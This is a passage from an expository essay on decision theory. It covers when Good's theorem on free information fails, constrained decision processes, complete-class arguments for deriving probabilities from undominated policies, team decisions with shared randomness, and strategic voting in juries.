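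Skyrms also lists the proof's assumptions. Observing must not spoil the thing observed. In an Abbott and Costello film, for example, Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, so it is already spent when he needs it. The agent must also be certain that she will condition on what she learns and then choose the best action. Someone who expects to misread the evidence, or to choose the worst action after reading it correctly, may have good reason not to make the observation.

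Good's theorem fails in Jeffrey's decision theory, where the agent conditions on her own act. Suppose a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, Jeffrey's formula values taking the opaque box alone at $600,000 and taking both at $401,000. Someone offers the agent a free look inside the opaque box. She knows she would take both boxes whatever she saw, since that would get her $1,000 more. Accepting is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty, so she declines. She would have no reason to decline under causal decision theory, where Skyrms shows that the theorem holds.

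Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem also doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* goes further, calling Good's conclusion "clearly false" before examining the proof's presuppositions. That is a fair criticism of the slogan that free information never hurts, but the inequality holds whenever its assumptions do.

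### Resources shared between observations

The agent in the derivation could fill in each row of her table without regard to the others. She can't do this if the rows draw on the same limited resource.

A hiker has room in her bag for one more item. A sun hat would add 1 to her utility if the day turns out fine, which has probability 0.9, and a raincoat would add 5 if it rains, which has probability 0.1. Comparing the conditional gains, 5 against 1, favours the coat. But she has to pack before she sees the weather, and the item is useless if the other weather comes. The hat adds 0.9 to her prior expected utility and the coat only 0.5, so she should take the hat. (If she could buy either item on the spot with the same ten pounds, the two rows would no longer compete, and she could decide after looking at the sky.)

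With the same four numbers, the other option can be better. Suppose a hospital has 50 beds and tests 1,000 patients. The test classes 900 as mild cases, who would each gain 1 from a bed, and 100 as severe cases, who would each gain 5. The hospital can't consider each result separately, because it would then admit everyone. It should compare the conditional gains, because 50 beds produce a gain of 250 if they go to severe cases and 50 if they go to mild ones. Comparing the weighted gains, 0.9 against 0.5, would wrongly favour the mild cases, because it ignores that admitting all of them would take nine times as many beds as admitting all the severe ones.

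What differs is how much of the resource each row uses up. The hat takes the same space in the bag whether or not the day is fine, while a policy of admitting severe cases uses beds only in proportion to how many severe cases there are. Economists handle both with one formula. According to *Equilibrium with State-Contingent Markets*, a person dividing a budget between two possible states of the world should make

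probability × marginal utility = multiplier × price

hold in each state, where the price is what she pays now for a unit of goods that she will receive only in that state. If the prices are equal, as with space in the bag, the probabilities remain in the comparison. If each price is proportional to the probability of its state, as with the beds, they cancel.

The multiplier also lets the hospital treat each row separately again. If it subtracts 5 for every bed it uses, a severe case is just worth admitting and a mild case isn't. Wentworth describes something similar in a company. If a factory in Shenzhen spends ten cents more on each item, a cashier in upstate New York has to charge about ten cents more, but she doesn't need to know why. In his account, a resource is roughly the small summary that connects many otherwise local decisions.

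Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives an example in which a limit on an average makes the best choice depend on where planning begins. A process is equally likely to take either of two branches. On the first, the agent has nothing to decide, and the process spends 20% of its time in bad states. On the second, the agent chooses between action a, which earns 10 dollars per step, and action b, which earns 20 but leads to bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. Choosing b would make that share 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 15%, so the agent must plan to choose a. But an agent who began at the point of choice, under the same limit, would choose b, since 10% is less than 12.5%. This violates Bellman's principle, under which the best policy from the start remains best at every point it leads to.

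Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, restore a form of the principle by changing the limit as the decision process proceeds. The first branch contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the expected share, which leaves 0.025 of the limit for the second. Because the agent reaches the second branch half the time, her limit there is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05, and b exceeds it. Under this stricter limit, the policy that was best at the start is also best at the point of choice.

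Dividing by the probability of the branch can also make a limit meaningless. In another example from the paper, a person wants to keep the expected share of time she spends broke below 30%. If she doesn't win the lottery, she will be broke 20% of the time. If her chance of winning is one in a hundred, her limit after a win is (0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2)/0.01 = 10.2, or 1,020% of the time, so she may squander everything. Haviv's remedy was to apply the limit to every path the process might take, but in his own example no policy can satisfy such a limit, because the first branch breaks it whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what a decision controls. This makes sense when the limit expresses a wish, such as not going broke, but a hospital with only 50 beds can't exempt patients it didn't choose to receive.

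### Rules that depend on the size of a score

Some models of choice use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. A logit chooser takes each action with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T, the "temperature", measures how erratic the choices are. With T = 1, the searcher goes to the library with probability 0.88 if her scores are the undivided 3 and 1, and 0.98 if they are the conditional 6 and 2. Failing to divide by P(o) = 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the temperature. If "not listed" had a probability of only 0.01 and the conditional scores were still 6 and 2, then with undivided scores she would go to the library with probability 0.51. It would be strange for someone to choose almost at random in an emergency just because emergencies are rare, so conditional scores are usually the better input for a model of human error.

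Poker programs use a different rule, regret matching. The regret of an action is how much more it would have earned than the strategy the program used. *Solving imperfect-information games via exponential counterfactual regret minimization* (2020) explains that the program then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. Multiplying all the regrets by the same number doesn't change these proportions. But the program adds up regrets over many rounds, and the chance of reaching a given situation changes when the opponent's strategy changes.

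Suppose that a situation arises with probability 0.9 in round one, and the program folds when calling would have earned 1 more. In round two the situation arises with probability only 0.1, and the program calls when folding would have earned 5 more. The undivided regrets are 0.9 for calling and 0.5 for folding, so the program calls with probability 0.64 in round three. With conditional regrets of 1 and 5, it would call with probability 0.17. The method needs the undivided regrets because its guarantee concerns the program's regret over the whole game, to which each situation contributes in proportion to how often it arises.

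### Observations with probability zero

If P(o) = 0, the undivided sum is 0 for every action, and the conditional expected utility is 0/0. The action the agent plans for o then has no effect on her prior expected utility. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) says the main advantage of counterfactual values is that they never cause problems in unreachable situations. A program can record the zeros and continue, but they give no guidance to an agent who observes o after all.

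In games these rows can affect what happens elsewhere. A shopkeeper threatens a ruinous price war if a rival opens across the street. If the rival believes him and stays away, the shopkeeper never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't lower his prior expected utility. To exclude such threats, Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, require strategies to be "sequentially rational", meaning that every decision must be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. To meet this requirement, a player needs a belief about how the game has gone so far, even at points that the strategies would never reach.

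Conditioning can't supply beliefs after observations that have probability zero, so Kreps and Wilson obtain them as limits. They change the strategies slightly so that every possible action has positive probability. Every observation that could occur then has positive probability too, and conditioning gives a belief after each one. If these beliefs approach a limit as the changes shrink to zero, that limit is "consistent" with the original strategies.

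In the film search, suppose the searcher's flatmate is ill and she is certain that he will stay in bed. After failing to find the film on Netflix, she reads in a note that he has gone out to look for it, but not where he went. He knew no more than she did about where the film was, so any small chance of his going out is the same in L as in S. Consistency therefore requires her to keep the odds between library and shop at three to two.

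It doesn't tell her where he went. Let q be her probability that he went to the library. If either of them can bring the film home, her going to the library is worth 6q + 10(1 − q), and her going to the shop is worth 8q + 2(1 − q), leaving out the cost of his trip, which her choice doesn't affect. The shop is better if q is above 0.8. She can consistently believe that a slip towards the library is nine times as likely as one towards the shop, in which case q is 0.9 however unlikely both slips are, and she should go to the shop. She can also consistently believe that the two slips are equally likely, in which case q is 0.5 and she should go to the library.

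Consistency is also less natural than it first seemed. Kreps and Wilson claimed that a player could always explain consistent beliefs by a single conjecture about the opponents' strategies. In *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, Kreps and Ramey (1987) show that this is false, and argue that requiring such a conjecture conflicts with the spirit of sequential rationality. An agent who maximises conditional expected utility after an observation of probability zero may be acting sensibly, but she needs a principle such as sequential rationality to justify it, because her choice at that point does not affect her expected utility over all worlds.

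### Observations on a continuous scale

If a thermometer could show any real number, each exact reading would have probability zero, even though some reading is sure to appear. The usual remedy is to replace the probability of the observation with a density, which is the probability per degree near the reading.

Suppose a boiler has a prior probability of 0.1 of being broken, and a thermometer in the house reads 15 degrees. The density of that reading is 0.08 per degree if the boiler is broken and 0.02 if it works. The undivided weights are 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 for broken and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for working. If calling an engineer gains 100 when the boiler is broken and loses 30 when it works, the undivided score of calling is 100 × 0.008 − 30 × 0.018 = 0.26, against 0 for doing nothing. Dividing by the total density, 0.026, gives calling a conditional expected utility of 10. As before, the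 division doesn't change which action scores higher.

This is justified because a reading between 14.99 and 15.01 has positive probability, roughly 0.02 times the density. The width of the interval multiplies every score equally, so it cancels, and the result converges as the interval shrinks. Skyrms extends Good's theorem to continuous cases in a similar way, by placing conditions only on intervals that have positive probability. Even so, prior expected utility determines the best policy only up to a set of readings with total probability zero. For example, changing a thermostat's action only at exactly 15 degrees would not change its prior expected utility, even if the new action were absurd.

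The result can depend on which intervals one shrinks, a difficulty known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Let x and y be two independent numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose an agent learns that they are equal. If she learns it from a meter that displays y − x and reads 0, the probability that x is above one half is 1/2. If the meter displays y/x and reads 1, the probability is 3/4, because a small error in the ratio allows a wider range of y when x is large. She learns that x equals y in both cases, but from different observations, so a bet on x that is worth taking after one may not be worth taking after the other.

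## Where the probabilities over worlds come from

The rule needs probabilities from the start, such as the searcher's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three places the film could be. Wentworth derives such probabilities by considering a system that pursues several goals at once, with doing well in each world as a separate goal. He assumes that no other policy *dominates* the system's policy, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Economists call an undominated policy Pareto-optimal, and statisticians call it admissible.

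Checking for dominance takes a utility for each world but no probabilities. The searcher has six policies:

| If listed | If not listed | Utility in N | Utility in L | Utility in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stream | library | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| stream | shop | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| library | library | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| library | shop | 0 | −2 | 8 |
| shop | library | −2 | 10 | 0 |
| shop | shop | −2 | −2 | 8 |

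Each of the last four policies would do better in N, and the same in L and S, if she streamed the film when Netflix has it, so she can discard those four without any opinion about where the film is. The remaining two are better in different worlds, so neither dominates the other.

Suppose she picks the library plan, and an observer wants to describe her as maximising a weighted sum of the three utilities. Her choice fits any positive weights for which 10·w_L exceeds −2·w_L + 8·w_S. This means w_L must be more than two thirds of w_S, as it is when w_L = 0.3 and w_S = 0.2. Wentworth's argument depends on such weights existing for every Pareto-optimal policy.

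### From undominated policies to weights

The proof is geometrical. Plot each policy as a point, with one axis for each world. With two worlds, the points that would dominate a policy x lie above it, to its right, or both. If x is Pareto-optimal, no policy has a point there. Suppose also that the set of attainable points is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. Then one can draw a line through x with every attainable point on one side and every point that would dominate x on the other. (With more than two worlds the line becomes a plane or hyperplane.) All points on the line have the same value of

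Σ_X w_X · u_X

for some list of weights w_X, where u_X is the utility in world X, and no attainable point has a higher value than x. None of the weights can be negative, because the dominating region extends without limit along every axis, and a negative weight would put part of it on the wrong side.

Only the proportions between the weights matter, so one can multiply them all by any positive number. Wentworth mentions two ways of fixing the scale. If one of the goals is an amount of money, giving it a weight of 1 makes the other weights prices. If the goals are all "the same goal" in different worlds, one can scale the weights to sum to 1 and read them as probabilities. The weighted sum is then the prior expected utility, and conditional expected utility follows as before.

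Abraham Wald proved a result of this kind in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), which compares statistical procedures by their risk, the expected loss at each value of an unknown quantity θ. A Bayes solution minimises the average risk under some prior distribution over θ. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, for any other procedure there is a Bayes solution whose risk is no higher at any value of θ. A statistician who distrusts priors can therefore restrict herself to Bayes solutions without increasing her risk at any value of θ.

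The lecture notes *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* illustrate the geometry with a commuter who doesn't know what the weather will be. Her losses are:

| Weather | Car | Public transit | Bicycle | Stay home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3 | 5 | 8 | 25 |
| Sun | 5 | 2 | 0 | 25 |

Staying home is worse than every other option in either weather. The bicycle has the lowest expected loss if the probability of rain is below 0.4, transit if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the car if it is above 0.6. Someone who sees her take transit can therefore infer that her weight for rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, but not its exact value. At exactly 0.4, the bicycle, transit, and any lottery between them have the same expected loss, so one set of weights can also fit many policies.

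Wald's statistician already has probabilities for the data at each value of θ. *Complete Class*, an essay on the foundations of decision theory, removes these by treating measurement error as part of the world, as the definition used here does. The essay favors this argument over the better-known Dutch book argument, in which an agent with inconsistent beliefs accepts a set of bets that guarantee a loss. Such an agent might reply that nobody is offering the bets, but it can't give that reply to someone who points out a policy that would do better in every world for the decision it actually faces.

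### An undominated option that no weights select

The proof needs a convex set, and a list of separate options isn't convex. Suppose there are two worlds and three options. A yields 10 in the first world and 0 in the second, B yields 0 and 10, and C yields 4 in both. Neither A nor B dominates C, since each yields 0 in one of the worlds. But if the first world has weight w and the second 1 − w, A is worth 10w, B is worth 10(1 − w) and C is worth 4. The larger of 10w and 10(1 − w) is always at least 5, so C is not the best option under any weights.

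The argument works if the agent can toss a coin. If it takes A on heads and B on tails, its average payoff is 5 in each world, which dominates C. Biased coins give the other average payoffs on the line between A and B. *Complete Class* makes the same point with payoffs of (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2).

This repair requires the agent to value a lottery at its average utility once the world is known. The agent must therefore already assign probabilities to coin tosses and maximise expected utility when betting on them, and the theorem extends this from coins to worlds. The essay acknowledges that mixing is much more central to the argument than the probabilities of the data were, and sketches a way to avoid assuming probabilities for coins by including each coin's result in the world. This step alone would undo the repair, because with heads and tails in separate worlds, the toss pays 10 in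 two of the four worlds and 0 in the other two, and no longer dominates a certain 4. The essay also relies on a theorem by Marcus Pivato about separable preferences, and only outlines how the parts of the argument fit together.

Even with a convex set, some of the weights may have to be zero. Suppose a farmer chooses a number t from 0 to 1, and her crop is worth t in a dry year and 1 − t² in a wet one. She chooses t = 0. No other choice dominates this one, because any other choice lowers the crop's value in a wet year. But t = 0.1 would gain her 0.1 in a dry year and lose her only 0.01 in a wet one, and t = 0.01 would gain 0.01 and lose 0.0001. If the dry year had any positive weight, a small enough t above 0 would give a higher weighted sum, so t = 0 is the best choice only if the dry year has zero weight. As *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) explains, a point like this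 is efficient but not "proper", and no weighted sum with strictly positive weights selects it.

*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that a point is Pareto-optimal if and only if it can be reached by maximising a weighted sum, then maximising another weighted sum among the points that tied, and so on for finitely many rounds. Some weights may be zero in early rounds, but all must eventually be positive. If there are finitely many worlds, observations and actions, and the agent can use lotteries, one round with all weights positive is enough, because the attainable set then has flat faces instead of curves.

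Zero weights affect the decision rule. If only worlds with zero weight produce an observation, that observation has probability zero, and the argument places no restriction on what the agent does after seeing it.

### Teams without a shared coin

Several decision makers may be unable to use the coin toss. Suppose two people must each choose A, B or C, and they can't observe anything or speak to each other. If their choices match, they get the payoffs above, and otherwise they get nothing.

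If each tosses a coin of their own to decide between A and B, they both choose A a quarter of the time and both choose B a quarter of the time. Their payoff is 2.5 in each world, less than the 4 they get by both choosing C. No other use of separate coins is better. If one chooses A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c and the other with a′, b′ and c′, they get 10aa′ + 4cc′ in the first world and 10bb′ + 4cc′ in the second. The square roots of aa′, bb′ and cc′ can't add up to more than 1. Writing g for the square root of cc′, the smaller of the other two roots is at most (1 − g)/2, so the smaller payoff is at most

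2.5(1 − g)² + 4g²

This reaches 4 only when g = 1, which means that both always choose C. Nothing the two can do separately dominates (C, C), so the team is Pareto-optimal. But whatever the weights, the team doesn't maximise expected utility, because either both choosing A or both choosing B is worth at least 5.

If they can both see the same coin, they can both choose A on heads and B on tails, and get 5 in each world. One fair coin isn't enough for every mixture. To get 7 in the first world and 3 in the second, they need a shared event with a probability of 0.7. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, state the general result for static teams, in which no member's action affects what another observes. The set of attainable outcomes becomes convex if the team can choose its shared randomness freely, but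 neither private randomness nor a fixed source of shared randomness is enough to make it convex.

They also prove that, for a given prior, neither kind of randomness improves the team's best expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery over policies is an average of the policies' expected utilities, so it can't exceed the best of them. In the example, the shared coin has an expected utility of 5 under any prior, and the better of "both A" and "both B" has at least that. A team that already has a prior therefore doesn't need the coin, which is needed only in the argument that is supposed to give the team a prior.

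In practice, a shared coin is often easy to find. A manager who writes both people's instructions can toss a coin and, depending on the result, tell both to choose A or both to choose B. Colleagues can agree in advance to use a public event unrelated to their decision, such as last week's lottery numbers. Two organisms that evolved separately may have no such event to rely on, and in that case Pareto optimality alone is not enough to describe them as one maximiser of expected utility.

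The shared event counts as a coin only if it is unrelated to the world. Meshram (2021), in *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games*, contrasts a coordinator, who only mixes the members' actions, with a counsellor, who sees every member's observations and sends them all a message. The coordinator doesn't improve the team's result, but the counsellor can, because the message carries information. If a counsellor could tell the two people which world they were in, they would get 10 every time.

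Shared randomness also can't produce every joint behaviour in which each member's action depends only on that member's own observation, in the sense that learning the others' observations would not help anyone predict the action. Anantharam and Borkar (2007), in *Common randomness and distributed control*, found a counterexample to the conjecture that it could, and *Revisiting Common Randomness, No-signaling and Information Structure in Decentralized Control* (2024) gives another in which every observation and action has only two possible values. A game that physicists use shows how this can happen. Two players each see a separate fair coin and answer yes or no. They win if their answers match, except that when both coins land heads their answers must differ. Fixed rules for answering win at most three quarters of the time, so choosing among them with shared randomness can't do better. Yet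 there are probabilities for the pairs of answers under which the players always win, even though each player's answer on its own is equally likely to be yes or no whatever the other's coin shows.

No known device produces those probabilities, but players who measure entangled particles can win about 85% of the time. *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* (Deshpande and Kulkarni, 2022) applies entanglement to a team of two who must jointly estimate a hidden state from noisy observations. Entanglement reduces their error when both observations are informative enough, but not when one member's observation is much better than the other's. The framework used here does not cover such behaviour, because each member follows a lookup table that a lottery may have selected.

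### Whether the weights are probabilities

Suppose the argument has supplied positive weights. Each weight appears in the weighted sum only as part of the product w_X · u(a, X), so doubling a world's weight and halving every utility in it changes no choice. An observer could assign the searcher weights of 0.3 for the library (L) and 0.2 for the shop (S), as before, or he could assign 0.25 to both and multiply her utilities by 1.2 in L and 0.8 in S. Both descriptions imply the same choices before she checks Netflix. They also imply the same choices afterward, because conditioning multiplies all the remaining products by the same number.

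Wentworth avoids this by assuming that the goal is the same in every world, so a unit of success counts equally in each. This is a substantial assumption, and choices alone can't confirm it. A hundred pounds is worth more to a man if his house has burnt down than if it hasn't. If he buys expensive fire insurance, we can't tell from the purchase whether he overestimates the risk of fire or would badly need the money after one.

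The commuter's weights might not express a belief. Suppose she has no opinion about the weather and wants to make her worst expected loss as small as possible. She should take the car with probability 3/5 and transit with probability 2/5, which gives an expected loss of 3.8 in both rain and sun. This lottery is also optimal for someone who thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. In her case, though, the 0.6 comes from caution about the losses in the table and would change if the losses did.

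*Complete Class* shows this gap more clearly by reusing the proof with people in place of worlds. If a collective decision is Pareto-optimal among the members of a group, and the attainable set is convex, the decision maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. This result closely resembles a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that is often used to defend utilitarianism. Here a weight of 0.3 measures one person's influence on the decision, not a probability. The essay calls the resemblance a "mathematical pun" and warns that two sums with similar proofs need not mean the same thing.

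Weights on people can nevertheless change by Bayes' rule. The essay describes a result by Andrew Critch about groups whose members disagree on how likely each observation is. Suppose two people begin with equal weights, and one gave an observation a probability of 0.8 while the other gave it 0.2. If it occurs, a Pareto-optimal plan weights their utilities in proportion to 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2, or four to one. The algebra is the same as for the searcher's conditioning. The better forecaster gains influence because each person was willing to have less influence in the cases they thought unlikely.

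### What behaviour the rule excludes

Conditional expected utility can fit any behaviour in a single decision if we choose the utility freely, so such a fit would reveal little about the agent. Let u(a, X) be 1 if a is what the agent actually does on seeing f(X), and 0 otherwise. The agent then maximises its conditional expected utility after every observation. By this standard, even a faulty thermostat that turns on the heating in a heatwave maximises its conditional expected utility.

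Wentworth expected that considering several decisions would change this. A reader named Thomas, who was writing a plainer version of the argument at Wentworth's request, wondered why it needed more than one decision. A poker player imagining what to do if her opponent raised, called or folded seemed to illustrate the argument with just one. As Thomas understood the reply, an agent that receives only one piece of information never needs to imagine a world inconsistent with it, so conditioning would be trivial. Thomas objected that an agent making a single decision might already receive any of several observations. Wentworth agreed that he had explained it badly and tried to explain it again.

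His second answer was that, when the agent makes only one decision, a utility over observations, u′(a, o) = E[u(a, X) | f(X) = o], can replace the utility over worlds, and the agent's behaviour doesn't show that it cares about the world behind the observation. When the agent makes many decisions, describing all the observations together may take more information than describing the world, so it becomes more efficient to represent one world that determines them all. He also thought the rule would then exclude some behaviour, but said he hadn't yet found an example to prove it.

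Thomas proposed an example with ten possible worlds and three kinds of observation, each with four possible values. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of values but only ten worlds. An agent with |A| available actions can assign an action to every combination in |A|⁶⁴ ways. Thomas counted only |A|¹² policies that choose separately for each kind of observation, since three tables of four rows have twelve rows. He concluded that some policies can't be maximising conditional expected utility. Wentworth hadn't checked the mathematics but called the argument qualitatively correct. Thomas later added a note that the numbers were wrong.

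The argument has a flaw that better numbers wouldn't remove. With two actions, |A|¹² is 4,096, which is simply the number of ways to fill in twelve rows. It is smaller than |A|⁶⁴ because each decision sees only its own observation, not because the agent maximises anything. And every one of the 4,096 policies maximises some expected utility. For each decision i, let u_i(A_i, f_i(X)) be 1 if A_i is the action in the relevant row and 0 otherwise, and add these up:

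u(A, X) = Σ_i u_i(A_i, f_i(X))

Wentworth's set-up allows this sum because the utility may depend on all the actions in any way. The claim about efficiency also needs a qualification. Each observation is a function of the world, so ten worlds can produce at most ten of the 64 combinations, and listing those combinations would take no more entries than listing the worlds.

The rule does exclude some behaviour if every decision is a choice between the same actions, judged by the same u(a, X). Suppose a woman takes the train whenever she has heard the traffic report, whether the roads are clear or jammed, and drives whenever she has missed it. Suppose also that the report is always right and nothing else she cares about varies. If she strictly prefers the train after either report, the train has higher utility on both clear and jammed days. Its average utility over the two must also be higher,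 so she can't prefer driving when she doesn't know. Only someone indifferent between train and car on both kinds of day could choose this way and still maximise expected utility.

With two actions, she can fill in the rows "clear", "jammed" and "no report" in eight ways. Six of them can be strictly best for some utility and some prior. The other two are taking the train after either report but driving without one, and driving after either report but taking the train without one. This gives the example Wentworth was looking for, but it requires an assumption that his general u(A, X) does not include.

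Neither decision has to be fully informed. Suppose a hospital has two surgeons, and which one is on duty is unrelated to how ill the patient is. One relies on a blood test and operates whatever it shows, while the other relies on a scan and never operates. If the first surgeon is strictly maximising expected utility, adding up her undivided sums over all test results shows that operating has a higher prior expected utility than not operating. If the second surgeon is too, the same addition over all scan results shows that operating has a lower one. They therefore can't both be strictly maximising the same utility under the same prior, although either surgeon's habit would look coherent alone.

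The rule can still describe these choices if we change what the utility depends on. Perhaps the woman enjoys driving only when she hasn't heard about the traffic, or the hospital values an operation differently depending on who performs it. If each decision can have its own utility, u_i(A_i, f_i(X)), the exclusions no longer hold. So an observer who wants to learn something from the rule must say in advance which differences between decisions the agent may care about.

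## What each decision maker maximises when the utility is shared

The two surgeons never treated the same patient, so neither had to consider what the other would do, but members of a team usually do. A cashier deciding how many umbrellas to put by the till should consider whether the marketing editor has advertised them, but she can't see his screen.

The derivation needs only one change. Pick a member i, hold everyone else's policy fixed, and group the worlds by what member i observes. As for a single agent, her entry for o_i affects only the terms for worlds that produce o_i. The best entry is the action a with the highest value of

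E[u(a, A_{−i}(f_{−i}(X)), X) | f_i(X) = o_i]

where A_{−i}(f_{−i}(X)) stands for the actions that the other members take in world X. If a set of policies is jointly the best, every entry for an observation that can occur must maximise this expression, because otherwise changing that one entry would improve the whole set. (The converse can fail, as "When separate choices add up to the best joint policy" explains.)

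Although the others' policies are fixed, their actions are not. Two worlds that look the same to member i may look different to a colleague, who then acts differently in each. Mahajan and Yüksel, in *Team Decision Theory*, give a small example with three worlds. The first member chooses up or down and can tell only whether the world is world 1. The second chooses left or right and can tell only whether it is world 3. They share a loss, which they want to keep small:

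| World | Probability | Up, left | Up, right | Down, left | Down, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The best policies are "up in world 1, otherwise down" for the first member and "left in world 3, otherwise right" for the second. Suppose the second member learns that the world is not world 3. Her colleague will go up in world 1 and down in world 2, so her undivided sum is 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for right and 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9 for left. If she had assumed that he would go up in both worlds, left and right would have tied at 0.9.

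### What a member has to know

To calculate the expression, member i needs the probabilities of the worlds and the other members' observation functions and policies. From these and her own observation, she can also work out what the others have probably seen.

Mahajan and Yüksel emphasise this part of the definition of a team, whose members must agree on the probabilities and on which actions and policies are available. Someone who acts several times counts as a separate member each time, so a person planning her day should account for her own later policies as she would for a colleague's.

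Members may know each other's policies because they agreed on them, because a manager wrote them, or because they have worked together for years. If a member is unsure which policy a colleague follows, she can treat it as another unknown feature of the world and assign each possibility a probability. The policies don't have to be good ones. If the editor never reads the stock reports, the cashier should plan for that.

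In *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth describes the film search in these terms. He acts on what he knows and on his prior beliefs about what his friends will know and do. Two friends might both reasonably check Netflix. Suppose, for example, that the film is there with probability 0.5, finding it adds 10 to their shared utility, and looking subtracts 0.1. One friend looks as soon as she gets home, but one evening in five her train is late and she doesn't look. No message from her will reach the other friend in time.

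He has found nothing among his parents' DVDs and is deciding whether to try Netflix. If she has already looked there, his search adds nothing. If she hasn't, he finds the film half the time. Searching therefore adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 to their shared utility on average and subtracts 0.1, so he should search, even though he will be repeating her search four times out of five. If he could learn whether she had looked, he would save 0.1 on those evenings, so the information is worth 0.08. When asking her and waiting for a reply would subtract more than that, they do better to risk searching twice.

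One reader of the essay suspected that the friends both check Netflix simply because neither has asked what the other will do, and said that a text message or a list of places divided up beforehand would prevent it. That may well be true of many real friends. If her train were never late and he knew it, his search would be a mistake, because it would gain nothing and lower their shared utility by 0.1. But an observer who sees only that both friends searched the same place can't tell whether the second search was a mistake.

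### Worlds where the action makes no difference

Worlds can also drop out of a choice in a second way, as they do on the evenings when she has already looked. Apart from the 0.1, those evenings contribute the same amount whether or not he looks. In general, a member i comparing actions a and b can divide the worlds that fit her observation into those where the choice affects the utility and those where it doesn't. The second kind adds the same constant to both sums, so only the first kind can favour one action over the other.

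She hasn't ruled these worlds out, and may well be in one. Which worlds they are can also change when a colleague changes policy, while the worlds her observation rules out stay the same.

Voting is the usual example. Suppose a defendant is convicted only if all three jurors vote to convict. He is guilty with probability 0.5. Each juror privately receives a signal, "guilty" or "innocent", which is right 70% of the time, independently of the others' signals. Every juror gets a utility of 1 from a correct verdict and 0 from a wrong one. A juror whose signal is "innocent" puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, so she would acquit if she were deciding alone.

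If the other two vote according to their signals, her vote matters only when both have seen "guilty". These are the worlds that fit her own signal:

| Defendant | Others' signals | Probability | She votes to convict | She votes to acquit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guilty | both "guilty" | 0.0735 | 1 | 0 |
| innocent | both "guilty" | 0.0315 | 0 | 1 |
| guilty | at least one "innocent" | 0.0765 | 0 | 0 |
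| innocent | at least one "innocent" | 0.3185 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows are the same for both votes. In the first two, the probability of guilt is 0.0735/(0.0735 + 0.0315) = 0.7, because two signals point to guilt and only hers points to innocence. She should therefore vote to convict, even though she thinks the man is probably innocent. Given her signal, voting to convict raises the probability of a correct verdict from 0.70 to 0.784. The gain of 0.084 is the probability that her vote decides the verdict, 0.21, multiplied by the increase in the probability of a correct verdict when it does, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

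The reasoning doesn't change her opinion of the defendant. If asked to bet on his guilt, she should still use 0.3, because the bet would be settled in all four rows, while her vote affects only two. She also doesn't need to notice that her vote is rarely decisive, since applying the rule to all four rows gives the same answer.

### Strategic voting in juries

The Condorcet jury theorem holds that a majority is more likely than any one of its members to choose the better of two options. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) pointed out that most proofs assume that people vote "sincerely", meaning as if they were deciding alone. In their model, it is not rational for everyone to vote sincerely, even though they all want the same thing. Sincere voting is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which nobody gains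 by departing alone. They concluded that the claim that majorities always do better still lacked a satisfactory foundation in rational choice.

In the example above, sincere voting works under majority rule. A juror's vote decides the outcome only when the other two disagree, and their signals then cancel out, leaving her probability of guilt at 0.3. This cancellation depends on the signals being equally reliable for guilty and innocent defendants. Suppose instead that 90% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones produce a "guilty" signal. A juror who sees "guilty" assigns guilt a probability of 0.69. But if the other two disagree, one of them has seen "innocent", which would be rare if the defendant were guilty. Given that disagreement, the probability of guilt falls to 0.46, and she should vote to acquit.

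Under unanimity, the jurors can't all follow the advice to convict regardless of their signals. If they did, every defendant would be convicted, and a juror would learn nothing from the others' votes. Her vote would always decide, so she should follow her own signal. If all three use the same policy, the consistent solution is for a juror who sees "innocent" to vote to convict with probability 0.31. The probability she assigns to guilt when her vote decides is then exactly 0.5, so she is indifferent between the two votes.

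Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, used a model of this kind to challenge the idea that unanimity protects innocent defendants. They showed that it can make both kinds of error likely, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people. With signals that are 70% accurate, the probabilities of error are:

| Jury | How jurors vote | Innocent defendant convicted | Guilty defendant acquitted |
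|---|---|---|---|
| Three, unanimous | by their signals | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Three, unanimous | strategically | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Three, two votes to convict | by their signals | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Six, unanimous | strategically | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Six, four votes to convict | by their signals | 0.07 | 0.26 |

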